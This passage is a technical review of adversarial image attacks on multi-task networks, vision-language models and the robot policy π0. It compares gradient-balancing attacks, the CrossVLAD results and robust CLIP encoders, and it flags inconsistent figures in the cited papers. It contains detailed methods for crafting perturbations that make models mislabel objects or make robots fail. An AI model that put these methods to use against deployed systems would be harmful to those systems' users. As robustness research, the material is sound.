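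The same variation makes PCGrad's gains uncertain. Its eight-point gain for three steps is smaller than the standard deviation on any of the four sets. The 23-point gain for five steps is more convincing, because it exceeds the largest standard deviation for that attack, 19.3 points. PCGrad also improved the result in all three cases, but without repeat runs, the average improvement is unknown.

### Why dropping objectives beat reconciling them

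PCGrad raised the three-step and five-step attacks to DRIFT's level but not above it. With all ten steps, it reached only 30.9%. Keeping only L₀ and discarding the other nine losses works far better. It also takes less computation, because L₀ needs one forward and one backward pass through the network and no earlier denoising steps, while PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each loss.

The main reason is that the attacker cares about the ten losses only as a way to make the robot fail. Patches optimised for any one of the first six steps broke nearly every task, while those optimised for any one of the last four broke almost none. Four objectives in the ten-step attack are therefore poor guides to the real goal, yet PCGrad removes the parts of the useful gradients that conflict with them. The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so correcting the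 first against the last shortens it by about 6%. That reduction is small, but the last step's own gradient also stays in the sum and continues to pull the patch in its direction.

The early losses already account for much of what happens in later steps. Tae and Lee gave π0 the patched image during one early step and the clean image during all the others. The velocity error shrank at first and then grew about threefold, because errors carry over from each step to the next.

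This explains the ten-step result better than the three-step one, since the first three losses are all good guides on their own. One of Tae and Lee's baselines, UADA, supports the idea that the sum of the losses is harder to optimise. UADA has a single loss, which maximises the change in the final movements after all ten steps. It therefore has no conflict between objectives, but it broke only 13.2% of π0's tasks. On the newer π0.5, its success rate on one set of tasks was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Three runs with rates of 100%, 2% and 2% would give those figures. If UADA's runs either produce a highly effective patch or fail almost completely, the difficulty lies in the search, which PCGrad wasn't designed to fix.

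In TGGR, by contrast, both objectives helped. Removing the target picture lowered the plain sum's success rate from 92% to 74%, and removing the target sentence lowered it to 82%. TGGR's attacker can't see the model it is attacking. Each target guides the image differently, and features that satisfy both may be more likely to transfer to that model. Tae and Lee's attacker has the exact model, so a second objective helps less once the first one works.

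DRIFT transfers poorly between π0 and π0.5. Even with larger patches of 64 by 64 pixels, those computed on π0 broke only 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, and those computed on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. Tae and Lee didn't test whether more denoising steps would improve transfer.

### Protecting photographs from image generators

Adversarial perturbations can also serve as a defence. Someone can perturb a photograph before publishing it so that image generators fail to edit it properly. This creates its own conflicts, such as between disrupting the generator and keeping the perturbation invisible. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) adapts PCGrad to this problem for pictures of faces, in a method called GRASP. According to the paper, NPGA, an earlier attack on classifiers, used a one-sided projection that favoured invisibility, much as TGGR favours the sentence. GRASP accounts for interactions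 between its losses, and the paper claims that the resulting gradient is effectively free of conflict. GRASP then clips the perturbation and smooths the image, either of which can reintroduce some conflict.

A single perturbation may also have to work against several generators. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* that PCGrad and MGDA are badly suited to this, because they add computation and assume that the tasks are compatible when different kinds of generator are not.

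Zhang and colleagues tested PCGrad but not MGDA. One experiment paired Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces images by removing noise step by step, with StarGAN, whose generator was trained to fool a second network. The other paired Stable Diffusion with VQ-VAE, which compresses an image into a list of codes and reconstructs it. The table gives the structural similarity (MS-SSIM) between each model's output with and without protection, so lower values mean a stronger defence. ATFS is the method they propose.

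| Method | Stable Diffusion (first pair) | StarGAN | Stable Diffusion (second pair) | VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, built for diffusion models | 0.639 | 0.801 | 0.618 | 0.919 |
| Attack built for the other model | 0.753 | 0.546 | 0.683 | 0.767 |
| Plain sum | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.796 |
| PCGrad | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.818 |
| ATFS | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.744 |

PCGrad did slightly better than the plain sum in three columns and slightly worse on VQ-VAE, with differences from 0.008 to 0.030. Mist ignores the other model, so it should score the same on Stable Diffusion in both experiments. Its two scores differ by 0.021, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

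Zhang and colleagues' explanation for PCGrad's weakness is flawed. They say that the two models' gradients are almost perpendicular on average and that this causes "destructive interference". They infer this from the models' different training objectives and report no measured angles. Perpendicular gradients don't interfere, since a small step along one leaves the other loss unchanged, and PCGrad would take exactly the same step as the plain sum. The gradients could instead be perpendicular only on average, agreeing on some steps and conflicting on others, and PCGrad would then change the steps where they conflict.

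The objection that projection is slow is also doubtful. For two models, PCGrad and ATFS both need two backward passes, to which PCGrad adds an inner product and two subtractions. Zhang and colleagues report about 2 seconds per image for ATFS and more than 15 for methods based on projection. Most of that gap must come from something other than the projection, such as the losses. Elsewhere they report about 5 seconds for 40 iterations of ATFS.

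ATFS changes the objectives so that they agree more. It chooses a patterned image z, such as stripes or a moiré pattern, and pulls the photograph towards it in the feature space of every generator:

minimise Σₖ ‖Φₖ(x + δ) − Φₖ(z)‖² over δ

Φₖ is the part of generator k that encodes the input image. ATFS then divides each model's gradient by its length, adds the results and takes the sign, which is about the simplest form of gradient balancing.

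For two models, dividing each gradient by its length does most of what conflict removal would do. The sum of two gradients of length 1 has an inner product of 1 + cos θ with each of them, where θ is the angle between them, and this is never negative. Once the gradients have equal lengths, PCGrad and MGDA also point in the same direction as their sum, except when the gradients are exactly opposite. Zhang and colleagues reject both methods, but the rule they use gives the same step as either one on normalised gradients. The sign step can still move a task's loss the wrong way. This happens to task B in the three-pixel example, because normalising gives it 8.5 times task A's weight and it needs 10 times.

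Their experiment also can't show whether ATFS does better because of how it combines the gradients. On Stable Diffusion, ATFS scores 0.512 and Mist, which targets only one model, scores 0.639 (lower is better). Mist has no conflicting gradients to resolve, so this part of ATFS's lead more likely comes from its new loss. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by running the plain sum and PCGrad with the new losses.

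MGDA remains untested in this setting. Without normalisation, it would favour whichever generator had the shorter gradient. Jiang and colleagues point out that its update also shrinks as the gradients point in more opposed directions, so implementations usually rescale the update, but its direction stays biased. A sign step would also fix only the length. With three or more generators, PCGrad, MGDA and a normalised sum can give different steps even when all the gradients have length 1. Zhang and colleagues protected photographs against three generators together (Stable Diffusion, StarGAN and VQ-VAE), but they show only example images for that test.

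## One image against many tasks and instructions

Unified VLMs are the multi-modal models most similar to the multi-task networks that DGBA attacks. Florence-2, for example, can caption a photograph, detect the objects in it, label a marked region or find a named object, depending on the instruction. Someone who perturbs a photograph before publishing it can't know which instruction a user will give, so one perturbation has to work for all of them.

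### How damage spreads between tasks

A perturbation aimed at one task often harms others too, and more so when the tasks share parameters. In their DGBA study, Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ratio they call attack transferability. For an attack on task x in a network with n tasks, it is

(1/(n − 1)) · Σ ARP(y) / ARP(x), summed over every other task y

where ARP(y) is the average percentage by which the attack worsens task y's metrics. A ratio of 0 means that the other tasks are unharmed, and a ratio of 1 means that they suffer as much as the target on average.

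Zhang and colleagues used APGD to attack one task at a time in six NYUv2 networks. The networks differ in how many of the trunk's five layers the tasks share.

| Shared layers | Segmentation attacked | Normals attacked | Depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

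The ratio for depth looks low mainly because attacks on depth harm depth itself so much. If the ratios and the published ARP scores come from the same runs, attacking depth worsened the other two tasks by about 19% with separate networks and 46% with a fully shared trunk. The damage rose from 2% to 41% for attacks on segmentation and from 9% to 54% for attacks on normals. So with full sharing, an attack on any of the three tasks does similar damage to the other two.

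These results come from only one network per level of sharing. The fully shared network also has a third as many parameters as the three separate ones, which may itself make it easier to attack.

These networks have separate output layers for each task, while a unified VLM uses the same parameters for every task and outputs all its answers as sequences of tokens. But the instruction can change which image features the model uses. Zhang and colleagues counted any damage to a task as a success, whereas the attacks on unified VLMs described below try to make the model give the same wrong answer on every task, which is harder.

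### Four tasks that must agree on the wrong object

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CrossVLAD, a benchmark of 3,000 MSCOCO photographs. In each one, the attacker has to make the model mistake a particular object for another, such as a cat for a dog or a bicycle for a motorcycle. The benchmark has 79 such pairs. The original object fills 10% to 50% of the image, and the object it should be mistaken for does not appear in it.

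The attack has a separate criterion for each task:

- **Captioning:** the caption mentions the target object and not the original one.
- **Detection:** the model reports the target object at the original object's position.
- **Region labelling:** the model gives the target's name when asked what is in the original object's box.
- **Localisation:** the model returns a box around the original object when asked to find the target.

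Two boxes match if their overlap is more than 60% of the area they cover together. The main score, CTSR-4, is the percentage of images on which the attack succeeds at all four tasks. It can't be worked out from the separate success rates, because an attack that succeeds half the time on every task could succeed at all four on half of the images or on none.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an attack, CRAFT, which doesn't use the tasks' losses at all. It takes the image encoder's features for the part of the image that contains the object, F, and compares them with text embeddings of the object categories:

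L = max(0, sim(F, other categories) − sim(F, target category) + 0.9)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the other categories include the original one. Lowering L makes the object's features resemble the target's name. The printed update rule would raise L, presumably by mistake. There is only one loss, so the attacker has no gradients to balance.

The table compares CRAFT with the best of four older attacks that Zhao and colleagues adapted to this goal. All attacks were white-box, and CRAFT took 100 steps with a budget of 16/255.

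| Model | Best older attack, all four tasks | CRAFT, all four tasks | CRAFT, at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 8.7% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 9.8% | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| Florence-2 | 26.4% | 47.1% | 60.9% |

The figures for UnifiedIO-2 can't all be right. If CRAFT succeeded on at least three tasks for 65.2% of images and on all four for 48.5%, its success rates on the four tasks would add up to at least 244.1%. The published rates add up to 240.4%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

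### One task's loss does almost as well

CRAFT has a much smaller lead over a simple attack that lowers the loss of a single task. Zhao and colleagues tried this attack for each task on Florence-2. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Loss used | Captioning | Detection | Region labelling | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
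| Detection | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Region labelling | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| Localisation | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 47.1 |

Attacking region labelling alone succeeds on all four tasks for 42.0% of images, five points below CRAFT. With 3,000 images, this gap is probably not due to chance, but it is far smaller than the 21-point gap between CRAFT and the best older attack.

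With these success rates, Zhang and colleagues' ratio is 0.31 for the attack on captioning, 0.35 for localisation, 0.67 for detection and 0.85 for region labelling. All four attacks target the same model, so shared parameters alone don't determine how far an attack spreads. The choice of loss also matters. Region labelling requires only the object's identity, which the other tasks also depend on. A target caption contains many words besides the object's name, and the target for localisation is just a position.

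CRAFT beats the region-labelling attack even at region labelling, 84.9% to 70.3%. An attack that directly lowers a task's loss should do at least as well on that task as one that doesn't use that loss, so the region-labelling attack was probably well short of its best possible result. A better-optimised version might close the five-point gap.

CRAFT also tends to succeed on different tasks for the same images. If its success on each task were independent of the others, it would succeed on all four for about 24% of images, half the actual rate. This may be because of the shared features, or because some images are easier to attack than others. Zhao and colleagues found that changing an object to a similar one, such as one animal to another, usually worked better than changing it to an unrelated one.

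An ablation shows that most of CRAFT's strength comes from using only the object's features. With no negative categories in the loss, the all-four score was 17.0% using features from the whole image and 46.0% using features from the object's region. Adding all the other categories as negatives raised the 46.0% by only 1.1 points, and using the original category as the only negative lowered it to 32.8%. The attacker therefore gains most from knowing where the object is. An ordinary object detector can find it, and CRAFT still scored 45% with boxes from the detector YOLOv10.

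### Searching with a population of perturbations

In August 2026, Lin, Dong and colleagues proposed CoEvoAttack in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. It also changes the object's features but works on nine perturbations at once, all inside the object's box. At every step, each perturbation moves along the sign of its gradient, with some momentum from earlier steps. The attack keeps the best three and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies and mixtures of those three. It also maintains nine text embeddings close to the original object's name and pushes the image features away from them.

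On Florence-2, CoEvoAttack's score for fooling all four tasks is 44.3%, against 42.0% for the single-task attack on region labelling. Lin and colleagues give CoEvoAttack's score as 62.3% in this comparison, but their main results list that figure as its score for fooling at least three tasks. CoEvoAttack also had a perturbation budget of 32/255, while the single-task figures are identical to those Zhao and colleagues obtained with 16/255. At 16/255, CoEvoAttack scored 44.1%, which reduces its lead to 2.1 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.6 if the two results are treated as independent samples.

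The comparison with CRAFT is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues got 35.5% on Florence-2 when they ran CRAFT themselves, and they don't explain why this is well below the 47.1% that Zhao and colleagues reported. CoEvoAttack beats the lower figure but not the higher one.

The ablation suggests that the population of perturbations contributes little to the all-four score:

| Version | All four tasks | At least three |
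|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole image | 24.6% | 38.5% |
| PGD inside the object's box | 31.1% | 44.4% |
| Box and evolving text embeddings | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Box and population of perturbations | 41.4% | 58.5% |
| Full attack | 44.3% | 62.3% |

Once the text embeddings are in place, adding the population raises the all-four score by 0.3 points and the other score by 3.5. The population also requires nine gradients per step, so the fair baseline would be the best of nine separate PGD runs from different starting points. Lin and colleagues prove that nine random starts are more likely than a single start to include a good one, but this is equally true of nine separate runs.

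It is unclear why the text embeddings help so much. The attack keeps them within a distance of 0.05 of the original name's embedding. If that embedding has length 1, they can differ from it by at most about 3 degrees, so pushing the features away from all nine should be almost the same as pushing them away from the original name. But in CRAFT's ablation, pushing the features away from the original name lowered the score.

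CoEvoAttack's results at different budgets show the tasks responding in different ways:

| ε | Captioning | Detection | Region labelling | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 36.3% | 35.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% | 56.9% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 44.1% |
| 32/255 | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |
| 64/255 | 73.3% | 60.1% | 88.6% | 58.5% | 41.7% |

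Localisation is the easiest task to fool at small budgets. If the model has to find a dog in a photograph that contains only a cat, a small perturbation may be enough to make it choose the cat. Above 8/255, however, the attack becomes less successful on localisation while it keeps improving on captioning and region labelling, and the all-four score stops rising at about 16/255. Giving localisation more weight at larger budgets might help, but neither CoEvoAttack nor CRAFT includes a localisation loss that an attacker could weight.

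### One answer to every prompt

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler version of the problem, in which one perturbed image has to produce the same answer to many prompts. The prompts asked for captions, classifications or answers to questions about the image, and the usual target answer was "unknown". An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched the target exactly.

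The obvious approach, which they call Multi-P, lowers the sum of the losses for several prompts. Their own attack, CroPA, also changes the prompts while it optimises the image:

minimise over δᵥ the maximum over δₜ of L(x + δᵥ, t + δₜ)

L is the loss for the target answer, δᵥ is the image perturbation, and δₜ is a shift in the prompt's embedding. The shift makes the target answer less likely, so the image perturbation has to work against increasingly hard prompts. Afterwards, the attacker discards δₜ and uses only the perturbed image.

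CroPA searches for harder prompts near those on its list, whereas min-max weighting gives more weight to the hardest goal on a fixed list. An attacker could use both methods.

At each step, CroPA picks one prompt at random and uses only the sign of its gradient, so a prompt with a large gradient gets no extra influence, as in SignTotal. Prompts on which the model is hard to fool don't get extra steps either.

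Luo and colleagues tested both attacks on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with a budget of 16/255 and one to 100 prompts. Both attacks improved considerably between one prompt and five but gained little from about ten onwards, especially the simpler attack. CroPA had the higher overall success rate at every number of prompts, so its advantage can't come from a longer list of prompts. The shifts in the embeddings are the likely cause.

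Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced CroPA's main findings but found that it did especially poorly on classification and captioning. Choosing prompts equally often evidently doesn't lead to equal success on them, so it would be worth testing weights that favour the prompts where the attack is less successful. CroPA's results also depended heavily on the random noise it started from, so Mittal and colleagues instead improved the starting point by first moving the image's features towards those of a generated picture of the target. CroPA took more than six hours to perturb 50 images on one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

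CroPA's perturbations worked across prompts but mostly not across models. Its success rate was around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and close to zero between models with very different designs.

### Attacking two related models in stages

Developers often fine-tune CLIP for tasks that need more spatial detail. DenseCLIP, for example, detects objects, and ZegCLIP divides an image into labelled regions. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for perturbations that would damage both a fine-tuned model and the original CLIP. They had access to both models and used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

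A first attempt to raise the two models' losses together reduced DenseCLIP's detection accuracy to zero but lowered CLIP's retrieval accuracy by only 15.7%. Attacking DenseCLIP alone had already lowered CLIP's retrieval accuracy by 9.0%.

Liu and colleagues blame gradient conflict, but they report no angles between the gradients. The results look more like gradient dominance, which they also mention. Their loss for CLIP may partly explain this. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between CLIP's outputs for the clean and perturbed images. When the two images are identical, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. If the joint attack used this loss and started from the clean image, DenseCLIP's gradient alone determined the first step.

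MT-AdvCLIP solves this by attacking the models one after the other. It uses 6/255 of the perturbation budget on the fine-tuned model, then adds a second perturbation of up to 2/255 against CLIP. By then the image has changed, so CLIP's loss has a useful gradient.

They report average success rates of 89.15% for DenseCLIP and 83.30% for ZegCLIP. The success rate is the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the fine-tuned model's task and CLIP's retrieval task. For DenseCLIP, detection fell by 78.8% and retrieval by 99.5%. For ZegCLIP, segmentation fell by 74.9% and retrieval by 91.7%. These figures don't show how often a single image fooled both the fine-tuned model and CLIP.

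Their ablation separates the order of the attacks from the division of the budget:

| Order | Budget for DenseCLIP | Budget for CLIP | Drop in detection | Drop in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP first | 6/255 | 2/255 | 98.0% | 14.5% |
| DenseCLIP first | 6/255 | 2/255 | 89.8% | 99.4% |
| CLIP first | 2/255 | 6/255 | 58.5% | 98.6% |
| DenseCLIP first | 2/255 | 6/255 | 60.7% | 99.4% |

The order of the attacks matters a great deal when CLIP gets the smaller share of the perturbation budget, because attacking DenseCLIP second, with a larger perturbation, undoes most of the damage to CLIP. Order makes almost no difference when CLIP gets the larger share. CLIP needs only 2/255 if it is attacked last, which leaves most of the budget for the detector.

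Some of these figures are inconsistent with others in the same paper. With DenseCLIP first and a split of 6/255 and 2/255, detection falls by 89.8% here but by 78.8% in the main results. With the split reversed, it falls by 60.7% here but by 40.0% elsewhere. The staged attack also took ten steps against each model, 20 in total, compared with ten for a one-stage attack.

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether balancing the gradients would have made the joint attack succeed. DGBA is a natural method to try because it would give CLIP a large weight while CLIP's divergence is still small. The attacker would have to start from a slightly altered image to avoid dividing by zero.

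### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested DGBA, PCGrad or min-max weights across the instructions of a unified VLM, and no other published work appears to have done so. Zhao and colleagues also did not try the plain sum of the four task losses, the baseline for all of these rules.

CrossVLAD and Florence-2 would suit such a test. Every attack should have the same budget, such as 16/255, and the same number of steps. Each would answer a different question:

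| Attack | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Region-labelling loss alone | Whether combining losses helps at all |
| Plain sum of the four losses | Whether the attacker needs a special rule |
| Gradients scaled to equal length, and DGBA | Whether one task dominates the sum |
| PCGrad | Whether conflict between the tasks matters |
| Min-max weights | Whether favouring the lagging task raises the all-four score |
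| CRAFT | Whether the attacker needs task losses at all |

Researchers should average each loss over its tokens so that captions don't dominate. They should test both DGBA and a version whose weights grow with the remaining loss, because that weighting suits targeted attacks better.

Min-max weighting fits CrossVLAD's main score best, because the score counts an image only if the attack succeeds on that image's hardest task. The gains could still be small, as they were for the task-oriented method in Bui and colleagues' targeted attacks.

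In the single-task results, the best attack on localisation succeeded on 73.6% of images. No attack can fool all four tasks more often than it fools the hardest one, so if 73.6% is close to the limit for localisation, a better combined attack could improve on CRAFT's 47.1% by up to about 26 points.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. CRAFT needs only the image encoder at each step, while PCGrad needs a separate backward pass through the model for each of the four losses. Researchers should therefore also compare the attacks at equal computing time, with the faster ones using the time they save to try extra starting points.

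Experiments should also omit one task when computing the perturbation and then test the image on that task. An attacker who can't foresee the instruction may face a task whose loss wasn't included. CRAFT might do better than the balancing rules on the omitted task, because it changes features that an unfamiliar task may also use.

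## Training models to resist these attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answers on perturbed inputs. At every training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

minimise over θ: the average over the training data of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)], with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k

PGD usually approximates the inner maximum. The developer has to repeat the attack at every training step because the parameters keep changing. With ten PGD steps per image, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The model also tends to become less accurate on clean images.

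For a multi-task model, the developer also has to choose which losses the attack used in training should increase. Some researchers have asked whether the extra tasks themselves give some protection, which would avoid much of this work.

### Do extra tasks make a model harder to attack?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that they do. Their theory considers an attacker who raises the average of M task losses with a perturbation of limited Euclidean length. To first order, the largest possible rise is proportional to the length of the average gradient:

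‖(g₁ + … + g_M) / M‖

If the gradients are independent and have zero mean and the same typical length, this falls as 1/√M. With four such tasks, the average loss rises half as much as the loss of one task attacked alone.

The survival ratio measures this cancellation. Cancellation makes it harder to harm every task at once, but it doesn't protect any single task, because an attacker who targets only depth can still follow depth's full gradient. The theory also assumes that no task dominates. When Mao and colleagues added tasks to a model one by one, the joint gradient became shorter each time except when they added depth. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth values.

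In their largest experiment, they attacked only the main task, a case the theory doesn't cover. They trained 110 models on Taskonomy, each with a main task and one extra task. The extra task improved the main task's performance under attack in 90 of them. Across all 110, the average change was a 10.23% improvement, with results ranging from a 59% improvement to a 17% decline depending on the pair of tasks.

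Ghamizi and colleagues tested the claim on 935 models and found no reliable benefit against attacks with a per-pixel budget. They did confirm it for attacks with a Euclidean budget. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Mao and colleagues, 110 models | Ghamizi and colleagues, main setup |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the extra task in training | 0.1 or 0.01, against 1 for the main task | Equal to the main task |
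| Attack | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 4/255 | PGD, 25 steps, ε = 8/255 |
| Measure | Performance under attack, compared with a single-task model | Rise in error under attack, relative to the same model's clean error |

The choice of measure alone can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an extra task lowers a model's clean error from 0.10 to 0.08 and leaves its error under attack at 0.60. Mao and colleagues' measure stays the same, but Ghamizi and colleagues' score rises from 5 to 6.5, so the model looks more vulnerable. This could matter in practice, since the extra task improved clean performance in 70 of Mao and colleagues' 110 models.

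Ghamizi and colleagues give detailed results for 20 pairs of tasks with equal weights. Under PGD, the extra task made the main task less vulnerable in 11 of the pairs. Every extra task made surface normals and occlusion edges less vulnerable and segmentation more vulnerable. Network size also mattered. With two larger encoders, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

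Some of the benefits also disappeared under a stronger attack. Each of the four extra tasks made occlusion edges less vulnerable to PGD but more vulnerable to Auto-PGD, raising the score under Auto-PGD from 81.77 to between 135.4 and 171.8. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that tuned task weights protected models against PGD but not against Auto-PGD or WGD because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients become less useful to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. Mao and colleagues used small weights for their extra tasks, so their models might have the same weakness, but some of their gains remained under attacks of 100 steps.

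Ghamizi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much one more task can add to a model's vulnerability. With equal weights, this limit is ε times the sum of the gradient lengths for the new task and the most vulnerable existing task. They conclude that the number of existing tasks, N, doesn't matter, but this doesn't follow because their limit is looser than necessary. For an average of gradients, the triangle inequality gives the same limit divided by N + 1, so a new task can do less harm to a model that already has many tasks.

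They advise choosing extra tasks by testing them on a smaller network first. Vulnerability on a small encoder had a correlation of 0.94 with vulnerability on a larger one.

Even in Mao and colleagues' results, extra tasks help much less than adversarial training. They attacked segmentation on Cityscapes with Houdini, an attack aimed directly at the segmentation score. An ordinary single-task model scored 5.04 and the best multi-task model 6.24, compared with about 49 on clean images. Adversarial training raised the single-task score to 17.05, and adding depth estimation raised it to 19.45. Adversarial training also lowered the single-task model's clean score from 48.58 to 41.95.

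### Balanced attacks as training data

In their DGBA study, Zhang and colleagues trained the fully shared NYUv2 network on five kinds of perturbed images. Three kinds came from single-task attacks, one from the plain sum of the gradients (Total) and one from DGBA. The table gives the ARP of three attacks on each trained network, all with PGD at ε = 8. The clean loss is the average percentage by which training worsened the metrics on unperturbed images.

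| Training examples | Clean loss | Attack on depth | Total | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 105.74 | 58.79 | 88.51 |
| Segmentation | 16.53 | 16.70 | 19.41 | 19.92 |
| Surface normals | 14.36 | 25.52 | 25.78 | 29.26 |
| Depth | 13.75 | 14.12 | 18.48 | 20.31 |
| Total | 16.07 | 13.16 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
| DGBA | 15.98 | 12.76 | 15.98 | 16.64 |

Training on DGBA examples gave almost exactly the same protection as training on Total examples. Across the five attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, the two networks never differed by more than 0.4 points. Against DGBA, a network trained on segmentation examples alone came within about 3.3 points of both. With a fully shared trunk, attacks on one task also harm the others, so it makes sense that learning to resist one attack helps against the rest.

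Adversarial training also removed most of DGBA's advantage as an attack. Its lead over Total was 30 points on the original network but 0.7 on the network trained with DGBA examples. The paper's introduction reports that DGBA is up to 18.65% more effective than the baselines on adversarially trained models, but that figure compares it with an attack on surface normals alone. Its largest lead over Total on these networks is 3.5 points.

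ARP compares each network with its own performance before the attack, so the remaining damage comes on top of the clean loss. If a score where higher is better loses 15.98% in training and then 16.64% under attack, it ends up 30% below its original value. The clean loss also varied by task. Training on DGBA examples cut segmentation overlap from 25.88 to 15.67 but made surface normals only 3.6% worse.

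Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-step FGSM examples, which reduced the clean loss to between 3.6% and 5.5%. Against DGBA with FGSM, the network trained on DGBA examples had an ARP of 11.91, compared with 9.65 for the one trained on Total examples and 8.83 for the one trained on segmentation examples, so balanced examples were worse training data here. However, Zhang and colleagues attacked these networks only with FGSM, and models trained on single-step attacks often fail against attacks with more steps.

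### Replacing the vision encoder

Adversarial training of a whole chat model would take a lot of compute. Because many chat models use CLIP's vision encoder, researchers instead fine-tune that encoder on perturbed images and put it back into the model.

The first such method, TeCoA, uses text labels. For a training image of a dog, it compares the perturbed image's embedding with the embeddings of "A photo of a dog" and similar phrases for the other classes, then adjusts the encoder so the correct phrase matches best. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this preserves the link between images and text that ordinary adversarial training breaks.

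*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA trains on a fixed list of classes, so it can distort the embeddings of anything not on the list. Its loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training can arbitrarily change the length, which chat models use too.

Their method, FARE, needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It trains the new encoder φ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean one:

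minimise over φ: Σ over images x of [max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²]

If this distance is small, the image's cosine similarity to every text stays nearly the same, including texts not considered during training. The rest of the chat model can stay unchanged, because clean images still produce roughly the same embeddings as before. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

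Schlarmann and colleagues tested both encoders, trained at 4/255, in the chat model LLaVA-1.5. They averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. On clean images, the average was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0, respectively. So FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it harms the model's normal performance less.

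### Robust encoders since 2025

Later methods mostly combine these two kinds of training signal. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces class labels with detailed captions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP as training on image-text pairs from the web while keeping both the features and the predictions close to the original model's.

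*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a caption loss to FARE's training loss. The method, DAFT, pulls the perturbed image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it the first method to use descriptive captions for adversarial training, although *Quality Text, Robust Vision* had already used them.

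They trained all the encoders on the same COCO images at 4/255 and tested them in LLaVA-1.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 43.0 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| FARE | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| DAFT | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 |

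All three methods help a lot, but the model still loses about half its accuracy at 4/255. DAFT leads FARE by about one point, which could be chance with 4,000 questions in total, though DAFT also did better on captions at every budget. Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images, especially for questions about text in the picture, where it fell from 45.3% to 26.4% with FARE and 25.2% with DAFT.

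DAFT's training attack raises two losses on the same image, so gradient balancing could apply to it. Wang and colleagues simply add the two losses, with a fixed weight of 0.5 on the FARE loss. Varying this weight between 0.1 and 5, in both the attack and the training, kept question-answering accuracy between 29.4% and 30.1%.

They also blame conflicting objectives for a drop in the captioning score under attack, from 41.5 to 36.3 or less, when the image was pushed away from a second wrong caption. But they measured no gradients, and a version that pushed the image away from all the other captions in the batch scored 41.2, so the number of competing objectives can't be the whole explanation.

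Resistance to small perturbations doesn't imply resistance to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust versions of CLIP on natural variations in images and found they usually did worse than ordinary CLIP.

### Defending the text as well

These encoders protect only the image input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) presents LEAF, a method that applies FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder by training it to give a slightly altered text the same embedding as the original. On AG-News, a news classification dataset, accuracy after a one-character change rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. The paper combines this encoder with FARE's image encoder and reports high accuracy under attack in both the image and text domains.

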